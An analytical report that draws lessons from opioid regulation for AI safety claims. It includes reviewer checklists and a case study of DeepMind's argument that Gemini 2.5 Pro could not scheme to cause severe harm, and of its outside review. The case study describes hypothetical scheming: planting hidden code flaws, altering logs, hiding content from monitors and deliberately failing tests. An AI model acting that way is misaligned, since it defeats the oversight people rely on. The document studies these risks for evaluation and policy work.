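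Unlike doctors with OxyContin, outsiders can send a released AI model thousands of requests, vary the wording and publish the results within days, without putting a patient at risk. This advantage is limited, though. Anyone could crush an OxyContin tablet too, and people soon did, but they couldn't quickly observe addiction that developed in thousands of patients over several years. Similarly, outsiders can quickly find a way past an AI model's filter, but they can't quickly measure how a year of use affects people. They also can't test models that a company uses only internally.

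The companies' proven conduct also differs greatly. Purdue admitted misbranding its drug with intent to defraud or mislead, and no comparable finding about a frontier developer's safety case is publicly known. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published unflattering results that Purdue would probably have kept private. It would be unfair to treat these companies as if they had already done what Purdue did.

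Still, the lack of a finding is weak evidence of good conduct when nobody has searched the files. Purdue had no such conviction in 2001 either, although its offence had been going on for more than five years. Many of the opioid failures also did not require fraud, so honest AI developers could make the same mistakes. FDA may have believed the sentence on abuse liability, and the manufacturers ran enriched trials openly.

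The table gives a judgement on each mechanism. "Fully" means that the conditions that produced the problem with opioids also exist in frontier AI, not that the problem is equally common or will do as much harm.

| Mechanism | Carries over? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Selected evidence | Fully | The developer chooses the tests and decides which results to publish. |
| Untested wording | Partly | A rating such as "low" goes beyond any single test, but Anthropic publishes its reasoning, and no regulator lends the word its authority. |
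| Narrow tests | Fully | Tests are often shorter and simpler than real use, and a model may also recognise them. |
| Stretched marketing | Partly | Executives can promise more than the technical reports support, but there is no close equivalent of sales visits to doctors, and customers can try the product themselves. |
| Partial safety features | Fully | A filter, like a crush-resistant tablet, can block one route and leave others open, though a developer can repair it faster. |
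| Weak follow-up | Partly | Developers can see much of how people use their models and can change them quickly, but they can also rewrite their own promises. |
| Dependent reviewers | Fully | Reviewers need the company's data and cooperation, and outside evaluators often need its permission to see anything internal. |

All seven carry over because they depend on who holds the information and who profits, rather than on chemistry. The size of the harm does not carry over, so nobody can use the opioid death toll to estimate how many people a misleading AI safety claim would hurt.

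### The dispute over approval before release

Some researchers conclude that AI needs approval regulation like that for drugs. *Certified Safe* (2024) defines this as a system in which a company can't legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it on the basis of safety experiments. Carpenter and Ezell list several proposals of this kind for AI, including one by Stein and Dunlop that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published in 2023.

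The main argument for approval is about incentives. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have strong reasons to obey the law and produce evidence because they can't enter the market otherwise, while large technology companies can treat fines as a regular business expense. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small enough for them to treat that way.

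Carpenter and Ezell add that approval can discipline a company even after its first product is on sale. A manufacturer that expects to submit new drugs wants the regulator to trust it, so it has reason to behave well with the drugs it already sells. This may help explain why approval restrained Purdue so little. In the years after the launch, Purdue depended heavily on a single drug, and it had less to lose from FDA's distrust than a company with many drugs awaiting approval. Frontier AI developers release new models every few months, so the threat of a slower or stricter next review could influence them more.

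FDA's approval of the OxyContin label gave doctors reason to trust its untested sentence on abuse liability. An AI regulator could likewise make a vague safety claim more misleading by approving it. Approval also does little to ensure later research. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

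Speed is another difficulty. OxyContin's review took almost a year. Between June and November 2026, Anthropic published risk ratings for three successive versions of Mythos, so a review that long would have ended after the version under review was obsolete. The delay could also make people less safe if a developer needed permission to repair a faulty filter. A regulator could exempt small repairs, but it would then have to decide which changes make a model a new product. Carpenter and Ezell consider this one of the hardest problems for AI approval, though they don't think it is impossible to solve.

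The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued in July 2026 that an FDA for AI would probably come to serve the largest companies and punish those out of political favour. It criticised the informal vetting the White House was already doing even more strongly. In its account, the government used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, even if they lived in the United States. Anthropic could not enforce the restriction, so it shut the models down for weeks. Nobody outside the talks knew what had made the models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough.

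Cato's complaint is partly an argument for formal rules. Cato concedes that a process set up by Congress would have to include public reasons and appeals, and it urges Congress to pass a law with clear limits on the regulator. Supporters of approval want many of the same protections. The remaining disagreement is about whether a regulator should be able to stop a release before anyone has shown that the model is dangerous. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models. Congress has not passed such a law.

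### Harm from cutting opioid doses

Opponents of strict AI rules can also cite the opioid record, because the effort to reduce prescribing hurt some patients. In 2016 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised doctors to taper opioids when the benefits no longer outweighed the harms. Some states and health systems turned this advice into dose limits and allowed few exceptions. Dasgupta and colleagues describe patients whose doctors dropped them for suspected drug-seeking when they needed more care.

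Fenton, Magnan and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term Risk of Overdose or Mental Health Crisis After Opioid Dose Tapering*, followed 19,377 patients whose doctors had lowered their opioid doses. In the second year after the taper began, the rate of overdose or withdrawal was 57% higher than before the taper, and the rate of mental health crises was 52% higher. Tapering may not have caused all of the increase, because some doctors may have lowered the dose when a patient was already getting worse.

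A larger study, *Comparative Effectiveness of Opioid Tapering or Abrupt Discontinuation vs No Dosage Change*, compared tapering and stopping abruptly with staying on the same dose in 199,836 people on stable long-term opioid treatment. Tapering was associated with a small increase in overdose or suicide, but the study found no significant difference for stopping abruptly. This does not show that stopping abruptly is safe, because the study could have missed a real effect, and sudden withdrawal can cause severe suffering without leading to overdose or suicide.

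Other results are mixed. In its revised guideline, CDC (2022) cites one study in which people who stayed off opioids for at least three months had about half the risk of overdose, and another in which stopping reduced overdoses but increased suicides. The evidence is enough to reject the assumption that a lower dose is always safer for someone who has taken opioids for years. It doesn't show that doctors were wrong to start fewer new patients on opioids, since patients who never start don't go through withdrawal.

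The same distinction is useful for AI. Delaying a new model mostly withholds benefits people don't yet have, whereas shutting down one they already rely on can disrupt their work overnight, as Cato says the Fable shutdown did. A regulator that can act before release has less need to shut models down later. It would still need to avoid the mistake behind the dose limits, which applied a single number to people in very different situations. New York's threshold of 10^26 training operations, a similar shortcut, is a sensible way to choose which models to examine, but it can't show whether a particular model is dangerous.

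## Questions for reviewing an AI safety claim, applied to one case

A reviewer rarely has the time or access to check everything behind a safety claim, so it helps to check first for the ways such claims have failed before. The opioid record suggests twelve questions: six for a safety case, three for a system card and three for a claimed mitigation. Some answers should stop the review, which means the reviewer doesn't endorse the claim until the developer repairs it. Stopping doesn't imply that the model is dangerous, because a developer can make a bad argument for a true claim.

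### Questions about a safety case

| Question | Opioid failure behind it | A good answer | Stop the review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exactly is the claim, and which decision depends on it? | OxyContin's label mentioned reduced abuse liability without giving a size or a comparison | The model version, its users, the kind and size of harm, and the decision | A key term has no definition, or nobody can name the decision |
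| Which steps rest on theory or analogy? | FDA relied partly on the good record of an earlier slow-release opioid | A list of every premise, its evidence and its untested assumptions | The conclusion needs a premise that the developer could have tested but did not |
| What exactly did the tests measure? | Purdue's zero for "withdrawal syndrome" counted how often investigators used a term | The tasks, the scoring rules, and full answers that the reviewer picks at random | The developer will not show the answers behind the scores |
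| Which users, uses and lengths of time did the tests leave out? | Trials of 12 weeks or less supported treatment that could last for years | A comparison of the tests with real use, including tools, memory and long sessions | The claim covers a common use that nobody tested |
| What finding would void the claim, and when does the claim expire? | No amount of abuse could refute the words "is believed to" | A failing result chosen before testing, an expiry date, and a list of changes that require a new review | No result would change the conclusion |
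| Who may publish a disagreement? | Doctors reading the label could not learn that an FDA reviewer had advised limiting competitive promotion | Written permission for the reviewer to publish its conclusions, with any redactions marked | The developer can suppress the conclusion without anyone learning of the review |

A developer can easily give an empty answer about what would void its claim, such as "We will consider new evidence as it emerges," which commits it to nothing. A specific answer would be "We will withdraw the claim if the filter stops fewer than 95 of 100 requests in any of these ten languages." Outsiders would then know what to look for, and the developer's own staff would have a clear reason to speak up if they found it.

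### Questions about a system card

| Question | Opioid failure behind it | A good answer | Stop the review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which safety results did the developer leave out? | A Purdue supervisor advised against writing up eleven possible cases of withdrawal | A list of every safety test the developer started, with a reason for each omission | The developer will not confirm, even privately, that the list is complete |
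| What will a busy reader take the summary to mean? | Some prescribers took "abuse-deterrent" to mean a safe opioid | Evidence from customers who read the summary and explained it in their own words | The summary drops a condition on which the result depends |
| Did the evidence come out before people relied on the product? | FDA reviewed a Purdue video more than a year after the company had stopped distributing it | Full results for the released version on the day of release | The results describe another version, or the developer promises them for later |

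The reviewer should check the reason given for each omission. "The test software broke" is a good reason if the records show the fault. "The result was unrepresentative" may be true, but the reviewer should ask to see the result.

### Questions about a claimed mitigation

| Question | Opioid failure behind it | A good answer | Stop the review if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which routes to harm does the mitigation leave open? | The crush-resistant tablet did nothing about swallowing, the most common route of abuse | Results for each route, including repeated attempts by the same person | Nobody tested the most common route |
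| Did harm fall, or only the number the developer counted? | Injecting and snorting of OxyContin fell, but some users switched to heroin | Outcomes with and without the mitigation, and evidence of where blocked users went | The developer claims less harm but counted only blocked requests |
| Who gets the mitigation, and who can weaken it? | FDA let doctors sign a weaker statement about their fentanyl patients' tolerance | A list of the products that have it, their settings, and who must approve a change | The developer can loosen it without telling the reviewer |

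A reviewer with only a day could begin by asking how the harm is defined, which results were omitted, and which routes to it were left open. None of these questions requires access to the model, and a bad answer to any of them can make further work premature.

### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google DeepMind has published a safety case detailed enough to question in this way. In the May 2025 paper, Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. This is an inability case, because the developer argues that the model is unable to do the harm. In a control case, the developer accepts that the model might be able to do it and argues that safeguards would stop it.

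The argument has two parts. The first is that a scheming model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: situational awareness (knowing what it is and where it is running) and stealth (acting without its overseers noticing). DeepMind reasoned that companies already oversee their employees well enough to stop nearly all of them from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need the stealth of the most skilled humans.

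The second part is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. DeepMind concluded this from the model's poor results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. If severe harm requires both abilities, lacking either one is enough to prevent it.

Suppose an engineer asks the model to repair a program, and the model tries to plant a hidden flaw. It needs situational awareness to recognize that the company's software logs its actions, and stealth to plant the flaw and alter the log without anyone noticing. A model without situational awareness would leave a record of what it had done, and even a model that had it would risk getting caught if it couldn't alter the log.

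### Four person-months of outside review

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) tested this argument using public documents. Six people each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Their contact with DeepMind was limited. The company clarified the main claim before they started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the bias of people assessing their own work.

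The reviewers also praised DeepMind for presenting its argument clearly, designing thoughtful tests and releasing them for others to use. They found it unusually open about how far its conclusion depended on those tests and what might be wrong with them. They later listed 20 objections to the argument's logic and evidence, ten of which DeepMind had already raised.

The reviewers first had trouble working out what the claim covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" in the safety case. In another paper, it had written that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. That may be right in principle, but a reviewer can't check a claim without knowing how much harm it rules out. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold: more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

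The claim was also unclear about which system it described. DeepMind had tested the model mostly by itself, but staff might use it with tools, stored memory and access to company code. The reviewers sketched a realistic deployment with eleven components, including the model, access controls, monitoring software and the people who approve changes. The tests covered only the model. DeepMind had limited the claim to "internal deployment" but had not explained whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

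By the standard in the first table, a review for a release decision should have stopped once it found that the harm was undefined. The same gap would matter much less in a research paper meant to demonstrate a method. The reviewers couldn't tell which purpose DeepMind intended. Google cited the safety case in the model's June 2025 model card, but the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* described the company's approach to misalignment as "exploratory" and set no explicit limit on acceptable risk. The reviewers applied the standards for a release decision, so their harshest conclusions are fair only if the company used the case to make one. They also described the gaps as typical of the field.

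One of the reviewers, Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the reviewers used to judge the case. Complaints that DeepMind had not followed the method's format therefore deserve less weight, but the missing definition and the unclear boundary of the system would be problems under any method.

### The analogy with human employees

DeepMind's argument depends on the premise that people under ordinary company oversight cannot cause severe harm. In a diagram of the argument, DeepMind described its evidence for this premise as "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found neither in the paper, only a short paragraph asserting that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. They considered this an intuitive analogy rather than evidence.

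They then looked for counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. One estimate put the cost to the British economy at up to £2.3 billion. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither failure required exceptional stealth, because a single bad change got past ordinary controls.

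CrowdStrike is a good counterexample to the premise as DeepMind worded it. Knight Capital is a weaker one, because its loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. Both incidents show that one approved change can do enormous damage, but because they were accidents, they don't show that a scheming employee or model would succeed. A model trying to cause such damage might only have to make a harmful change look like an honest mistake, and DeepMind offered no evidence that this would take the stealth of the most skilled humans.

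The analogy may also fail because models differ from employees. A model can work much faster than a person and write more code than its overseers have time to read, and many copies of it can share the same flaw. DeepMind acknowledged some of these differences but did not explain why its conclusion held despite them.

A company can also give a model the awareness it lacks. If an employee includes the internal security manual with a coding task, the model no longer has to discover how the monitoring works, so its failure to do so in a test is much less reassuring.

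### What the sixteen tests covered

The reviewers counted the eleven tests of situational awareness as about three distinct tests, because nine of them required the model to realise that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file. The other two involved repairing a broken tool and finding information in logs. A model could also fail the tests because it was bad at using tools or gave up too early, even if it understood its situation well.

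The reviewers found two of the five stealth tests particularly informative. These tested whether the model could do something forbidden and then hide the evidence, and whether it could phrase prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it. The reviewers thought two other tests were weak evidence against DeepMind's conclusion. In one of these, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without detection, although this may reflect persuasiveness more than stealth.

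Overall, the reviewers found moderate evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the abilities the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the stealth or awareness that would matter in real use. DeepMind had also not tried to rule out the possibility that the model recognised the tests and failed them on purpose.

More tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. The reviewers note that outside testing alone cannot show that a system's failure probability is as low as around one in a billion, the level other industries typically require when a system could cause severe harm. They also wanted other evidence, such as records of how DeepMind controls changes to its models and who has the authority to stop a release.

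### Wording, timing and expiry

DeepMind stated its conclusion with different degrees of confidence. The paper's abstract calls the models "almost certainly incapable" of the harm, while the diagram says a model "could not" cause it. *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company's technical report on the model family, gives the risk of severe harm as "low" because of the models' limited situational awareness. It does not mention that the awareness tests were mostly variations on a single task. It does include results from outside testers, who thought the model could not cause catastrophic harm when it schemed but might cause minor harms, such as gaming how its work is scored.

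The company also published some information late. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), updated on May 9, said a detailed technical report would follow once the 2.5 series was generally available. In August, British lawmakers called the delay "a troubling breach of trust" and criticised a "minimal" model card without substantive detail on outside tests, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025). DeepMind replied that it stood by its testing and reporting and was keeping its public commitments. The safety case came out in May, so the public had part of the argument before the full report.

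DeepMind expected the case to hold for immediate successors to the tested models within four months. A time limit is useful, but the company did not say what change in a model would make the claim invalid sooner. This matters because developers are deliberately improving some of the abilities involved. An AI agent that understands its situation and plans well is more useful to customers, but it may also be better at scheming.

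Later tests show why a safety case needs to expire. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* reports that Gemini models misbehaved about 2% to 3% of the time in simulated scenarios, and up to 8% of the time when an automated auditor tried to provoke them. Gemini 3 models also produced notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5 models. These tests measured the models' tendencies, not their ability to cause severe harm, so they don't refute the 2025 claim, but they are a good reason not to extend it to newer models without new evidence.

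DeepMind is not known to have replied publicly to the April 2026 review. Ten days before the review's date, the company released version 3.1 of its framework, which includes a specific capability level for stealth and situational awareness. A commentator on *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the level's definition vague and could not tell which tests would decide whether a model had reached it. If the commentator is right, outsiders still don't know which test result would invalidate a claim that a model is below the level.

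### A customer gets the model without the oversight

DeepMind's case was about use inside Google, but many companies build products on Gemini. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) examines whether such a customer could rely on that case. It uses a fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp's chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software.

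The team concluded that RobotCorp could not simply adopt DeepMind's argument, which assumed that Google's staff and systems would oversee the model. A customer "acquires the AI, not the oversight environment", so RobotCorp would have to show that its own oversight was good enough. The team argued that DeepMind's inability case was really a control case, because it relies on human oversight as well as the model's lack of ability to make harm difficult.

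The reviewers' threshold for severe harm was also too high for RobotCorp's purposes. It was $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses from faulty code below $10 million. Even a perfect argument against billion-dollar disasters would not have addressed the risk of a $50 million recall or of a robot injuring one worker.

The exercise had the same lead author as the April review and used an imaginary company, so it doesn't independently confirm the review's findings. But the point about oversight holds without an experiment, because a customer does not receive Google's security staff along with the model.

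The team proposes shipping a model with conditions of use, as makers of safety-critical components in other industries do. The conditions would list the oversight a customer must provide, the known ways the model fails, and the exact version the evidence covers. RobotCorp's draft safety case, for example, would be valid for three months. If the company switched to a newer Gemini model, the agent would lose permission to add code until the team had checked the new version.

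### How confidence shrinks in a long argument

An argument can be weak overall even when each step is well supported, because every step adds some doubt. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, calculated how quickly this doubt builds up, using part of a safety case about cyberattacks. In it, a developer claims it can spot a new kind of AI-assisted attack and take the model offline within seven days: one to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut down the model.

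This part of the argument has seven components. Each of the three time limits needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant, which makes six. The seventh is the reason to think meeting all three limits is enough. If the components are independent and each has a probability *p* of being right, the probability that all seven are right is *p*^7. For that to be 95%, *p* must be 0.95^(1/7), or about 99.3%.

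The chance that all seven components are right falls quickly as each becomes less certain. It is about 70% if each has a 95% chance of being right, and about 48% if each has a 90% chance. These seven components are only a small part of a full safety case.

A second method adds up the doubts. To keep the total at 5%, each of the seven components can have only about 0.7% doubt, so each again needs about 99.3% confidence. This method gives a cautious lower limit on overall confidence even when the components are related, because it counts overlapping doubts more than once.

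Multiplying the probabilities is accurate only if the components are independent, and in practice they often aren't. The same team, budget and information might support both detecting an attack and shutting down the model. If the team is understaffed, both may fail together. The effect depends on whether the developer needs both steps or only one of them, as this example with two steps at 90% confidence each shows:

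| Relation between the steps | Confidence if both must hold | Confidence if either one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| They always fail together | 90% | 90% |
| They are independent | 81% | 99% |
| They never fail together | 80% | 100% |

A weakness shared by two steps makes the overall confidence higher than multiplication suggests when both steps must hold, but it can remove nearly all the benefit of having two when one is meant to back up the other. DeepMind's case relies on this kind of backup, because it holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness. But Barrett and colleagues point out in their August paper that both conclusions rest on the same method of testing. If the model deliberately did badly, both sets of tests could mislead.

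The calculation also suggests that the part of DeepMind's case most in need of work is the premise that severe harm requires both abilities. Suppose a reviewer is 90% confident in each set of tests but only 70% confident in that premise. If the tests were independent, overall confidence would be about 69% (0.70 × 0.99). If they always failed together, it would be 63% (0.70 × 0.90). Making the tests independent would therefore add only about six percentage points, while raising confidence in the premise from 70% to 90% would add at least 18.

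These numbers measure confidence in an argument, not the chance of a disaster. If a reviewer is 69% confident in DeepMind's argument, that doesn't mean the model has a 31% chance of causing severe harm, because the model may be harmless for reasons the argument doesn't mention.

The numbers are also easy to misuse. Each uncertain step lowers the total, so a developer that spells out every assumption can look less certain than one that hides them. The probabilities are often guesses. Barrett, Fox and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts so that others can reproduce the estimates, but the estimates may still be wrong even if they are reproducible. The arithmetic is most useful for finding the weakest step, and a reviewer should be suspicious of a precise total for a long argument.

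### Box-ticking and false assurance

A list of questions can become a form to fill in, where developers learn which answers reviewers like and reviewers stop thinking once every box has an answer. Most of the opioid training courses that auditors checked met every requirement, yet five years of reports could not show that the programme had reduced harm. Feakins and colleagues have a related worry about turning safety-case arguments into hard standards. They value safety cases for letting engineers argue that a particular system is safe instead of following fixed rules.

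The review of DeepMind's case provides some evidence on this objection. Before the structured analysis, each of the six reviewers read the case alone and wrote down any doubts. These notes already contained many of the later findings, and the reviewers with the most relevant experience had found the most. The structured analysis also failed to develop several of the early doubts, such as that a model might scheme a little rather than perfectly or not at all. A reviewer should therefore read the case and note any doubts before turning to the twelve questions, and should not expect the questions to replace expertise.

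Box-ticking is also harder if the reviewer asks for records instead of assurances. For example, a reviewer can choose one score, ask for the model's answers behind it and regrade a sample of them. Barrett and colleagues propose also testing the person who approves the release. That person would have to explain the safety argument without help from AI, predict how the conclusion would change if a particular result were wrong, and list anything they did not understand. This seems increasingly useful now that AI can write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company fully understands. Barrett and colleagues designed such tests but have not tried them.

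The objection that safety cases give false assurance is more serious. A well-organised document can persuade people more than its evidence justifies, especially if its writers leave out awkward facts or define the system narrowly. Feakins and colleagues discuss a critic who thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence, from the start of development until the system goes out of use. Their reply defends the method well, but it does little to defend AI safety cases that developers write only when a model is ready for release.

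DeepMind's case shows that writing out the argument can also reduce false assurance. Because the company stated its premise about human oversight as a separate step, outsiders could find it and look for counterexamples. The short statement in the Gemini 2.5 report that the risk was "low" gave them much less to examine. But publishing the argument can't help if the developer will release the model whatever the reviewers find. Before starting, a reviewer should ask which findings would delay the release and who has the authority to delay it.

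A reviewer who finds a safety case too weak can also suggest a smaller decision. In the RobotCorp exercise, the team could not justify using the coding agent as the chief executive had proposed. The team limited the plan to product development staff, added controls, and changed the decision from whether to use the agent to whether to fund more work on the controls and evidence. RobotCorp could make that decision with a much weaker safety case, because the agent would not yet be writing software for robots that work beside people.
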